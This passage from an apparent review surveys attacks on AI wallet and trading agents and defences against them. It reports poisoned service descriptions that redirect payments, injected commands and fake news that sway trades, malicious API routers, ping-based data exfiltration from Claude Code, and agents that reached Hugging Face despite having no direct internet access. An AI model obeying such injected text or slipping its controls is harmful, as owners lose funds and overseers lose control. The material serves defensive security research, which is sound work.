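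The usual x402 method is safer for an agent's owner than a token allowance in one important respect, because nobody can redirect the money after signing. But the recipient's address comes from the seller's bill. If a hostile service puts the wrong address there and the agent accepts it, the signature fixes the payment to that wrong address. The study by You and colleagues does not cover deception before signing.

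The researchers suggest that the wallet compute the nonce from the terms of the purchase, which ties the payment to one order without a new contract. They also suggest restricting who can submit the payment, but most merchants would need a separate contract to receive the money and forward it. A minimal version they built rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests and cost about 25% more in network fees than a comparable direct transfer.

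In a test with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the approval screen showed the forwarding contract's address instead of the merchant's. Unless wallet makers change what they display, a user who checks the recipient would see an address she doesn't recognise.

Some research on x402 describes ways to cheat merchants, such as using one payment to obtain two services. These attacks don't involve manipulating the agent that pays.

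### Flaws that need no deceived model

Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, looks beneath the model, at the software through which agents trade. He distinguishes two classes of attack by how success depends on the language model L:

Structural: P(success | L) = 1 for every L

Semantic: P(success | L) varies with L

A structural attack exploits a flaw in the protocol or platform, so replacing the model doesn't help. Prompt injection and false memories count as semantic attacks because some models resist them better than others.

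Louck reports 33 structural vulnerabilities on three platforms, although one of them is a combination of three others.

| Platform | What it does | Findings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoralOS | Coordinates agents and pays them through escrow on the Solana blockchain | 11 | 9 demonstrated on running software, 2 from code |
| Fetch.ai uAgents | Helps developers build agents that find one another through a central directory | 8 | Mostly from code |
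| AP2 version 0.2.0 | Google's reference implementation of the protocol | 14 | 1 demonstrated on running software, the rest from code |

In the clearest example, CoralOS hires an agent on another server, requests a payment address from that server, and puts the address into the escrow payment without checking that it belongs to the agent. No language model takes part in this step. Louck ran the real CoralOS function against a server he controlled, and the function accepted his address. His demonstration stopped just before the payment because he had trouble getting enough test coins.

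The flaw is dangerous when that server hosts somebody else's agent or when an attacker has taken over the server, because an attacker could then collect the fee for an honest agent's work. If the buyer had knowingly hired the person who runs the server, that person's address would be the right one.

In another demonstration, Louck set up a fake version of the directory that Fetch.ai agents use to find one another. An agent accepted the address it got from the fake directory and sent that address a message containing a payment credential. In practice, an attacker would first have to hijack internet traffic to the real directory. Louck's 100% success rate applies to attackers who have already done this, so it isn't the chance that an attempt on a live system would succeed.

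The same caution applies to nine flaws that depend on timing. In one, two requests arrive so close together that both spend the same authorisation. This never happened when a single process handled payments. With two processes, it happened in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between the check and the payment, and in every trial when Louck synchronised the requests. He counts such flaws as structural because an attacker can choose the timing.

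Some of the 33 findings are not attacks on a purchase. One bug makes a Fetch.ai agent save the wrong private key, so the agent loses access to its first wallet when it restarts, and its owner loses money without any attacker. Others, such as private keys stored in an unencrypted file, are ordinary security mistakes that would matter in any financial software.

This preprint has a single author, who demonstrated only about a third of the findings on running software. A proof from code can be sound, since anyone can read the faulty lines, but it doesn't establish that a company using AP2 has the same flaw, because AP2's reference implementation is sample code that companies are supposed to adapt. Three of the 14 AP2 findings affect only the Python version, and the Go version already handles those parts correctly. Three others come from gaps in the protocol's specification. These are more worrying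 because a developer could follow the specification faithfully and still reproduce them.

Louck also proposes a defence called PCAT, a separate program that checks messages between agents and commerce services.

### Routers that can rewrite a model's answer

An intermediary can also alter a payment order on its way from the model to the agent. Many developers reach models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several model companies through one account. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router can read everything that passes through it, including the model's instructions to its tools, so a dishonest router could replace a payment address that the model had chosen correctly. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into responses, 17 accessed Amazon cloud credentials planted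 as bait, and one took ether from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed to it. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so the 2% rate for malicious code may not apply to established companies. Keeping the private key out of the model's context would have prevented the ether theft, but it would not stop a router from altering a payment order.

### Eight models read a poisoned description

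One of the CoralOS flaws allows a semantic attack. CoralOS downloads agent descriptions from a marketplace without checking a signature, so an attacker who controls or impersonates the marketplace can insert instructions into the descriptions. The attacker uses a structural flaw to deliver the instructions, but the theft succeeds only if the buyer's model follows them.

Louck tested this second step separately. Eight models read the description of a payment service, which contained an instruction to send the money to the attacker's address. He used three wordings and three settings for the randomness of the model's output, and ran 20 trials of each combination on each model, 1,440 in all. The attack counted as successful only if the model selected the attacker's address for the payment, not if it quoted the address while refusing.

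| Model | Attack success rate in 180 trials |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The results don't follow the size or price of the models. Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, refused every time, while the larger GPT-4o usually obeyed. Louck concludes that safety training matters more than size. That is plausible, but he didn't compare versions of the same model with and without such training.

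The 0% results offer limited reassurance because each model faced only three versions of the attack, many times over. Louck gives an upper limit of 2% for the models that never obeyed, but this limit applies only to those three texts. An attacker could write others, and in the tests on AP2, rewording alone raised one attack's success rate from 32% to 90%. The 100% results are harder to dismiss, since an attacker needs only one text that works, though a newer model may well refuse it.

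The preprint's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The eight models' success rates in the table average about 47%, but Louck reports that each of the three wordings succeeded between 48% and 56% of the time. He tested the wordings equally often, so their average should also be about 47%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the large differences between models.

### How the vendors responded

Louck notified all three vendors on 6 July 2026 and withheld the full technical details until 4 October. When he published the preprint in late July, neither CoralOS nor Fetch.ai had given him a substantive reply. Version 1.4.0 of CoralOS had fixed one of the 11 findings, a timing flaw in its x402 budget, but the code behind the other ten was unchanged.

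Google's reward program for flaws in open-source software declined the AP2 reports because of the tier they fell into under its rules. That seems to be a decision about eligibility, so it doesn't show whether Google's engineers think the flaws are real. Louck also filed three of them as security advisories on GitHub, where AP2's developers publish its code.

Louck and colleagues reported to AP2's vendor that product text could expose another customer's payment methods. They say the vendor accepted this as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on another unresolved issue and the attack still worked when they wrote their paper. The vendor was still reviewing their separate report on false product claims.

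## False information and persuasion without any hidden command

Suppose a wallet agent's owner has told it to buy promising tokens. A stranger who holds a worthless token could post a command for the agent to buy it. He could instead post a false report that a large exchange is about to list the token. The report contains no instruction, but it may lead to the same purchase.

Both posts add text to d, the outside data in the notation of the first section. Unlike the command, which works only if the model mistakes data for an order, the false report works when the model treats it as data, as the developer intended. Patlan and colleagues put tags around text from X to mark it as data, but the tags wouldn't help here, because the agent is supposed to use data when it decides what to buy.

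A filter that reads only the message has a similar problem, because a true report and an invented one can have the same wording. The filter then has to pass both or block both. Telling them apart takes information from outside the message, such as the exchange's own announcement. Louck and colleagues tried this kind of attack on AP2's shopping agent, using false claims about stock.

### Fake news against a trading agent

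*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), by Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University, gives the most direct comparison of false facts with injected commands. They built a simple stock-trading agent on GPT-4o-mini. For each decision, the agent reads a stock's price, statistics computed from past prices, its own position and the news. It then chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker can only post text that ends up in the news.

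An attack succeeds if it changes the action or the number of shares from what the agent chose without it. The researchers also repeated the decision 150 times with no attack, and it never changed, so the results aren't due to randomness in the model. The whole study covers roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, of which 6,750 belong to this comparison:

| What the attacker added to the news | Attack success rate |
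|---|---|
| Invented hard news, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake readings of price statistics | 64.8% |
| A claim that several sources agree | 61.6% |
| A selective choice of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim that opinion has turned | 50.7% |
| All false information (3,750 runs) | 61.7% |
| All injected commands (3,000 runs) | 13.8% |

The gap is large, but some of it comes from the test's design. One of the four kinds of command was meant to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent has none. Excluding that kind raises the success rate for commands from 14% to 16.2%. The texts with selected evidence also told the agent to decide on that evidence alone, which is close to a command. The 14% rate is specific to this test. In CrAIBench, injected commands succeeded in at least 34% of attempts against the same model.

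Two of the invented reports, each about 30 words long, worked every time on all 15 stocks. One was about the chief executive's arrest, and the other was about a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. In a test on three stocks, adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines made no difference, but none of those headlines contradicted the false report.

Wording mattered a great deal in one case, the arrest report, which stopped working when Wang and Saxena removed either its source or its urgent phrasing but kept the claim the same. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. This may be right, but they tested each wording of the report on only one stock, five times.

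The attack's success also depended on what the agent was about to do. Fake price statistics changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the genuine statistics in its context already supported the purchase. An invented arrest is harder to check because the context contains no other information about it.

More capable models did better, but the false information still changed many of their decisions. The five strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. In most of the tests, the false item was labeled as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item with that label. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the news, they changed 46% of Claude's decisions and 60% to 72% of three other models' decisions. These were the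 12 texts that had worked best in earlier tests, so the rates for a typical false headline would be lower.

The same Claude model never paid the attacker in Louck's test of poisoned service descriptions. A model can be very good at refusing instructions from untrusted sources and still accept false information from them.

False news can change an agent's trades without losing it money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices with an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A daily campaign of false good news left it $1,309 better off on average than with no attack, because most of the stocks it was tricked into buying went up. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309. The attacker controlled the agent's trades but couldn't move prices, and had no shares of his own to sell in this simulation.

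### From stocks to crypto tokens

Agents that trade crypto tokens based on posts should have the same basic weakness, because they make the same kind of decision, often with the same models. The percentages can't be applied to crypto, though, because they depend on the agent's instructions, the stocks and the invented events.

Some differences probably make crypto agents easier to exploit than the stock agent. A report about one stock changed the stock agent's decisions about another only 7% of the time. But anyone can issue a token with a name much like another's, so a crypto agent may have trouble telling which token a report is about. Listed companies also have to publish important news in official filings, which an agent could check, while many tokens have no equivalent. And an attacker can cheaply acquire a large share of a small token and sell it to the agents he has deceived, which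 would be far harder with bitcoin.

Many agents may also believe the same post at once. In an earlier survey, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Traders in real markets read different news and react differently, so the result suggests what could happen if such agents came to dominate a market. None of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed both checks where a news item came from and compares it with other sources.

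*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment for cryptocurrency itself. Its agent decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold bitcoin, using prices and news from 60 days in March and April 2023. The attack made small changes to real news stories, such as changing a number, a cause or the direction of a trend. It kept only versions that stayed close to the original and were hard to identify as false. It also used the agent's reactions to find which kinds of change worked best.

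About 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were false, and its decision changed on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Its return fell only slightly, from 23.50% without the attack to 22.27% with it. Three rival attack methods changed fewer decisions, and the agent earned more under each of them than with no attack, up to 52.73%. With only 60 decisions, the return depends heavily on a few lucky or unlucky days.

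The full attack combined false news with changes to the agent's own instructions that encouraged habits such as overconfidence. Someone who can only post on the internet could not make those changes. Without them, the attack still changed 14 decisions, so most of the effect seems to have come from the false news.

Giving the agent a summary of recent price movements reduced the number to 11. The summary is a sensible check when a story contradicts the market, but it depends on accurate price data. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an attack that replaces the prices, X posts and Reddit posts an agent requests with false ones that support each other. The attacker has to compromise the service that supplies the data, which is much harder than posting a rumour.

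Price and trading data can mislead even when they are accurate. In wash trading, someone buys from himself to make a token look popular, and the ledger correctly records those trades. An agent that copies the trades of successful wallets could be misled into buying the token without reading any posts about it. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) notes that research has concentrated on measuring such manipulation, while defences for copy trading have received little study.

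### Token promotion by groups of accounts on Moltbook

Posts on Moltbook show how easily one operator can make a token look widely supported. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines nine days of posts and comments on the site. The largest coordinated operation it identifies posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 agent names, about 18 times per name. The message was for minting, or creating new units of, a token called CLAW.

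They found signs of coordination in 3,734 agents, or 13.7% of the total, and conclude that these agents were part of a coordinated campaign. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the signs include similar names and activity at the same times, and agents that follow the same 30-minute schedule will often be active together by chance. Thousands of identical messages are much better evidence.

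It's less clear that the CLAW posts were meant to persuade anyone. A minting message may just be a request for new tokens, which the operator repeated to collect more. But an agent that judged a token's popularity by how many accounts mentioned it would have been badly misled. Votes were no more reliable, since one popular Moltbook post explained a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it.

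There is no known evidence of an effect on real trades. The archive that Zhang, Mei and colleagues used contains posts, comments and profiles but no wallet records, so it can't show whether any agent bought CLAW because of the campaign. Zerhoudi and colleagues confirmed that some of the Ethereum addresses posted on Moltbook had past transactions, but that alone doesn't show that a post led to a trade. To show an effect, researchers would need to match purchases of a promoted token with the wallets of agents that had read about it.

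### When agents buy from other agents

A seller's agent can also mislead a buyer's agent directly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft built to study this. Customers' agents search for a restaurant or building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. Each customer wants certain items and features at the lowest price. The businesses and money are fictional.

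Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. One version listed fake awards and certificates, another gave made-up reviews and customer numbers, and a third warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more versions contained injected commands. The researchers counted how many payments the dishonest business received.

| Buyer's model | Fake awards, fake reviews and fear | Injected commands |
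|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the dishonest business | Often took all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for fake awards and reviews | Often took all the payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, made so few payments of any kind that its results reveal little about manipulation.

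Injected commands did more damage here than false claims, the reverse of the result in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, probably because the agents were looking for different things. A trading agent acts on news, but a customer who wants cheap tacos and outdoor seating hasn't asked for an award-winning restaurant. A false claim about the seating would have been a harder test. The stronger injected command also contained false claims, including one about a disease outbreak at a named competitor.

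Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some of the tests. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest seller with a fast enough agent may therefore not need to lie.

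### One false listing and two sources

Suppose an owner gives her agent $1,000 and tells it to buy any small token that a large exchange is about to list, because listings often raise the price. An attacker who already holds a small token posts a false report that a large exchange will list it. If the agent acts on a single report, it buys the token, and the attacker sells to it.

Some made-up numbers show how much a second source should help. Say that the odds of a real listing this week are 1 to 99. A report appears 90% of the time when a listing is coming and 3% of the time when it isn't, so one report makes a listing 30 times as likely relative to no listing:

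odds after two reports = (1/99) × L₁ × L₂

Here L₁ is 30. L₂ measures how much more likely the second report is if the listing is real than if it's false, given that the first report has appeared.

| What the agent has seen | L₂ | Chance that the listing is real | Average result of a $1,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | – | 23% | Loses about $410 |
| Two independent reports | 30 | 90% | Gains about $120 |
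| One report and a copy of it | 1 | 23% | Loses about $410 |

The last column assumes that the token gains 20% if the listing is real and loses 60% if it isn't. The owner's rule of buying only after two independent sources report the listing changes the expected return from a loss to a gain. But a copy of the first report would appear whether or not the listing was real, so it adds no information. If the agent counts the copy as a second source, it makes the same losing purchase as it would after one report, but with 90% confidence that the listing is real.

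An attacker can easily make a false report seem to come from two independent sources. They can reword the post and publish it from a second account, or wait for a news site or another agent to summarise it, perhaps in good faith. An agent that checks only whether the account names differ can't tell that both reports came from the same person.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how much adding articles changes the forecasts of models that predict events from the news. They planted false articles among 17.4 million real ones and asked the models 500 questions whose answers were already known. In one case, five false articles raised the forecast chance of insolvency in 2025 from 15% to 95% for Tether, which issues a dollar-backed token.

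After one of the forecasters read a single article, 56% of its forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. After five articles, 74% did. Five balanced articles on the same subjects raised 30% above that mark, so the false claims caused only part of the shift. The forecasters were small open models, and they did not trade on their forecasts.

Two defences had much the same weakness as the owner's rule. The researchers first restricted the forecaster to well-known publishers, which stopped false articles from obscure sites. When they relabelled the same articles with well-known publishers' names, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. They then had the model make a separate forecast from each article and take the middle forecast. This nearly neutralised a single false article, but five still succeeded 52% of the time because they often outnumbered the real ones.

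Several agents aren't necessarily independent sources either. Wang and Saxena had three analyst agents read the same news and debate it before a trading agent acted. False information changed 74% of decisions, compared with 75% for an agent working alone. When another agent combined the analysts' separate assessments into one summary, the rate fell to 9%. All three analysts had still read the same false report, so the improvement came from the cautious summary rather than new evidence about whether the report was true.

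To verify a listing, the agent could check the exchange's own announcements, at an address the owner had saved in advance, instead of counting posts. One genuine announcement is better evidence than any number of posts about it. But official accounts can be hacked. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 index of US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

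## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

Developers can defend a wallet agent in four places: in the model, at the boundary between instructions and data, in the wallet, and in the protocols through which agents trade. Researchers usually judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate, but this is a poor guide when strangers can send input to the agent as often as they like, because they can keep trying until an attack works.

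### Repeated attempts and spending limits

If each hostile message succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per message | 100 messages | 500 messages | 5,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% (about Freysa's rate) | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

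Cutting p, the chance that a single message succeeds, from 1% to 0.1% lowers an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 messages from 99% to 39%. But an attacker who sends ten times as many messages gets back to 99%, and posting is free on most social networks.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all three of Louck's poisoned descriptions every time, and sending it the same three texts another thousand times would probably achieve little. The formula also understates what an attacker gains by learning from each failure. Rewording raised the success rate of one attack on AP2 from 14% to 56%.

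A spending limit works whatever the value of p. Suppose ordinary code in the wallet refuses to send more than D dollars a day, and the owner notices a theft after T days:

loss ≤ D × T

If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and its owner checks once a week, an attacker can take at most $700 between checks, even if the model obeys every message. The attacker can take nearly that much in small payments. At $3 each, the price of the fake Python licence, 33 payments fit under the limit each day and total $693 in a week.

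A limit on each transaction is much weaker without a daily limit as well. Under Bankr's default limit of $500 per transaction, a thief would need about 350 payments to take the roughly $174,000 that Grok's wallet lost. Someone might notice before the thief finished, but a script could send the payments quickly.

### Training and warnings in the model

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and tested eight of the methods. Four of the eight change only the text the model reads: repeating the user's request after the outside data, putting markers around the data, paraphrasing it, and adding a warning. These four barely slowed the agent and left it about as useful as before, but they gave almost no protection.

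Those tests used only GPT-4o-mini, which was small and old by 2026 and followed every poisoned description in Louck's experiment. Warnings may work better on newer models. Training can also work better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues' fine-tuning cut the success rate of memory attacks on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%.

Low rates like that one depend on how the attacks were written. In 14 of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, software searched for wording that works, but the standard tests of defences still use mostly hand-written templates. A defence can therefore do very well on a benchmark without being tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

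Defences in the model also leave false information largely untouched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused Louck's injected commands but still often traded on fake headlines.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and other institutions, assumes that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, which is trusted code outside the model, checks every action against a policy and blocks those that break it. In a wallet agent, the monitor would sit between the model and the signing key.

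The paper applies this view to eleven real attacks on agents and proposes three mechanisms: separating instructions from data, giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, and tracking where information flows.

The most direct cure for prompt injection would be to separate instructions from data. Operating systems can do something similar with memory by letting a program write to an area or run code from it, but not both, so that data from a stranger can't simply run as code. The equivalent for an agent would be a language model that provably ignores instructions in anything labelled as data. The paper acknowledges that this may not be attainable and describes most current attempts as best-effort heuristics.

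Perfect separation would also be too strict for many jobs. For example, an agent using an unfamiliar payment service must follow the instructions on that service's website. And separation wouldn't stop an attacker from supplying a bad value, such as the wrong account number on an invoice, because the agent is supposed to copy that value from the data.

A practical substitute is to have the model plan its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside data. CaMeL, one such system, then runs the plan through an interpreter that enforces a security policy. This works if the user can specify the whole task in advance, but works badly if the next step depends on what the agent finds, as when a user asks it to buy from whichever seller has the best reviews. Wang, Li and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences could not handle such tasks.

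On the AgentPI benchmark, two defences that check the agent's actions, Progent and Melon, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call a different tool. They did little against attacks that changed a value, a condition or a calculation. For example, an agent tricked into paying an invoice to the wrong account still uses the correct payment tool, so a rule that only checks which tool is called would not stop the theft.

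The defences also had serious drawbacks. An agent using Progent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. Task Shield made the agent take about three times as long, because a second model had to review its actions.

Information flow control deals with values more directly, by attaching a label to each piece of data that records where it came from and stays with it as the agent uses it. A rule could then forbid any payment to an account number that came from a stranger's document. This would block payment of the altered invoice, but also of the first genuine invoice from every new supplier, so the system must let an authorised person or rule accept a particular value for a particular purpose. Security researchers call this endorsement, and deciding when to allow it is an old and difficult problem.

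Language models also make labels harder to use, because they combine everything in their context. If the context contains one stranger's post, the software has to assume that the post may have influenced the whole answer and give all of it the stranger's label. After a few steps, every piece of data carries every label, which makes the labels useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each input affects the output, for example by removing the input and running the model again, but presents this as a direction for research.

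To limit an agent's permissions, someone must write down what it may do. An owner who says "pay my usual suppliers" has not specified who they are. The paper calls for software that translates such instructions into formal rules and then checks that both permit the same actions. According to the paper, this check can't be fully reliable because ordinary language is ambiguous.

The paper shows convincingly that familiar security principles explain the eleven attacks, but it does not show that anyone can yet apply all three mechanisms to a general-purpose agent. Applying them to a wallet would be an easier start. Much of the difficulty comes from the variety of things an agent might do, whereas a simple payment has only a recipient, an amount and a currency, and the wallet's owner can write rules for those by hand.

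### Controls in the wallet

Ordinary code can enforce four kinds of control on a wallet.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of recipients | Payments to an attacker's address | Bad purchases from permitted sellers | The owner must add each new seller |
| Spending limits | Loss of the whole balance | Repeated small thefts | Large genuine payments fail |
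| Separate read and write modes | Payments made while the agent reads outside text | False facts that the agent carries into the paying mode | An extra step before each payment |
| Confirmation by a person | Payments the person recognises as wrong | Payments that look right | Delay, and approvals out of habit |

An allowlist would have stopped the theft from Grok's wallet and the redirected payment in Patlan and colleagues' Discord experiment, but it does not prevent misuse of the things it allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code let some commands run without asking the user, including ping, which tests a network connection and looks harmless. An injected instruction used ping to send secrets to the attacker, hidden in the address it looked up. A token contract or exchange on a wallet's allowlist may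 also have harmful uses that the owner never considered.

Combining several rules can also weaken them. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, puts each payment through eight checks, including a maximum amount, an allowlist and a review of first payments. An owner can have several policies at once, and the wallet pays if any one of them permits the payment. If one policy allows $50 per payment for daily expenses and another allows $5,000 for emergencies, the agent can always spend $5,000 unless the emergency policy has another condition.

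*AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that gives the agent more power. Bankr lacked this safeguard when a membership token reportedly widened the powers of Grok's wallet.

*Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) describes a wrapper that adds controls to the standard x402 payment software. It limits spending per payment, per day and per website, and it blocks duplicate payments. The per-website limit does little against an attacker with several websites, so the daily limit is more important. The wrapper also removes personal data from payment requests. Stantchev tested how well it does this, but not how much money the limits save.

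One defence is to give the agent separate modes for reading and paying. In read mode, the agent browses and compares sellers but has no payment tool, so a hidden command on a web page can't make it pay while it is browsing. In write mode, it can pay, but it sees only the user's request and a short, fixed set of results, such as a seller's name and price. A false price or a made-up review can still affect the purchase because the results come from the pages the agent browsed.

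Confirmation works properly only if the wallet's code requires it. In CrAIBench, the confirmation rule was only an instruction to the model, so an attacker could plant a false memory that approval had already been given. If the code requires the owner to press a button on their phone, a false memory can't replace that step. The owner can still press the button without looking, or the screen may not show the real recipient, as in the MetaMask test.

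### Stating what a transaction is for

A wallet that receives only an address and an amount can't check whether the payment serves the owner's purpose. Algithami proposes a Transaction Intent Schema, a standard format for agents to state a transaction's goal unambiguously. A companion format, the Policy Decision Record, would document how the wallet applied its rules, so that someone could verify the decision later. Both are items on a research agenda, and he presents no tests of them.

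*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys similar proposals in which the user states a desired result, such as exchanging one token for at least a certain amount of another before a deadline. Competing programs called solvers then look for a series of transactions that achieves it, and a valid solution must meet every condition. A language model can state such a goal fairly easily but would struggle to write the exact contract calls.

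For trading agents, *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) defines intent as a specification with four parts:

Sₜ = (Tₜ, Rₜ, Mₜ, Uₜ)

T lists the permitted actions, markets and accounts. R sets hard limits, for example on borrowing and on the number of orders. M tightens those limits when the market is unstable, and U tightens them based on the state of the account, such as recent losses. The intended actions are those that satisfy all four parts, so a program can check a proposed trade without interpreting natural language.

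*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) moves the check onto the blockchain. The user signs a mandate in advance, such as one for up to three items at no more than $100 from an approved vendor, and a smart contract releases the money only if the payment fits the mandate. Since the contract holds the funds, a misled agent can't bypass the check.

These defences stop an agent or an intermediary from departing from the stated intent. They don't help if the agent states that intent after reading hostile text, because the wallet will then enforce the attacker's wishes. The owner, or software that the attacker can't influence, has to set at least the outer limits.

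### Checking the transaction that actually executes

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this principle in a guard that holds the signing key, so the agent can only propose transactions. Ghosh assumes that an attacker may fully control what the agent proposes.

The guard first runs the proposed transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and records what happens to the wallet. It refuses the transaction if money would go to a person's account that isn't on the owner's list, if an untrusted contract would keep permission to withdraw tokens, if ownership of one of the wallet's contracts would change, or if the transaction involves a token the guard has no price for.

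It then checks the value of the exchange. Let V be the value leaving the wallet, apart from payments to approved recipients, and let L be the part of that value for which the wallet gets nothing back. With the settings in Ghosh's tests, the guard requires

L ≤ 0.03 × V + $25

earlier losses + L ≤ $5,000 per session

An agent exchanging $10,000 for ether could therefore lose up to $325 in fees and poor prices. Since prices are uncertain, a solver (a program that either proves a condition or finds a counterexample) checks that the rules hold for every price within 0.5% of the expected one.

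Such a check can be correct and still fail to protect the wallet, because the blockchain's state may change before the transaction executes. For example, a token's creator who controls its transfer fee can set the fee to zero during the check, then raise it to 90% before the transaction executes and take most of the payment. Ghosh calls this state drift. The guard therefore attaches conditions to the transaction, such as the minimum amount the recipient must receive. The wallet tests these conditions as part of the same transaction. If one fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, though the owner still pays a network fee.

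Ghosh compared several defences on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios allowed | Total taken by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Simulation and policy check, without the attached conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Fixed allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

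All nine failures of the full system were slow drains, in which the agent made a series of exchanges with an attacker's trading pool. Each exchange lost about 1.8%, within the 3% rule, and only the session budget stopped the drains, after losses of $4,530 to $4,760. This is the same weakness as in the calculation of many small payments under a daily limit, with the same defence. The budget resets with each session, so an attacker can repeat the drain in a new one.

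Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the transactions in about half of the scenarios. The model prevented 58% of the attacks, compared with 93% for the guard. Seeing the simulation made the model better at spotting a fake trading pool but worse at spotting a pool that the attacker could alter afterwards. It stopped three of five attacks of the second kind without the simulation and none with it, apparently because it treated a clean result as a sign of safety.

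Ghosh points out that the same person designed the attacks and the defence, so these percentages don't estimate protection in actual use. The contracts were also simplified, and the work is a preprint. An audit of the first draft found that the guard had failed to count a loss when a token's creator diverted part of a payment.

The last experiment put real models in control of the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted the same ten tasks, for 20 episodes in all. Six of the tasks contained an injection:

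| Injection | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the attacker's address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion of a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Extra "fee" in a price quote | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| Token giveaway that drains the wallet | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter intervened |
| Request to hand over ownership of a vault | Declined | Tried to comply, but a safety filter intervened |
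| Documentation naming a fake bridge | Proposed the deposit, and the guard refused | Proposed the deposit, and the guard refused |

The models themselves stopped eight of the 12 attempts, a filter in the software that ran the agent stopped two, and the guard stopped two. The evidence that Haiku twice tried to comply is its own report. Each model received each injection only once, and a single refusal is compatible with almost any true success rate for that injection. Ghosh had told the agents, truthfully, that they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than usual.

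A bridge is a service that moves assets from one blockchain to another, and a deposit to a fake bridge looks exactly like a deposit to a real one. In the scripted version of the fake-bridge attack, Opus 5.5 also approved every fake deposit when it acted as a reviewer, so adding a second model wouldn't have helped. The guard blocks these deposits without recognising the fraud. It refuses every bridge, including genuine ones, because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately. An owner who wants to use a bridge has to approve it by name, and must then be able to tell the real one from the fake.

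The guard takes about a fifth of a second or less per check and adds $0.10 to $3 in fees per transaction on Ethereum, depending on how busy the network is. It works only if the agent has no other way to sign transactions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service for downloading software, which made requests on their behalf.

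### Repairs to the protocol

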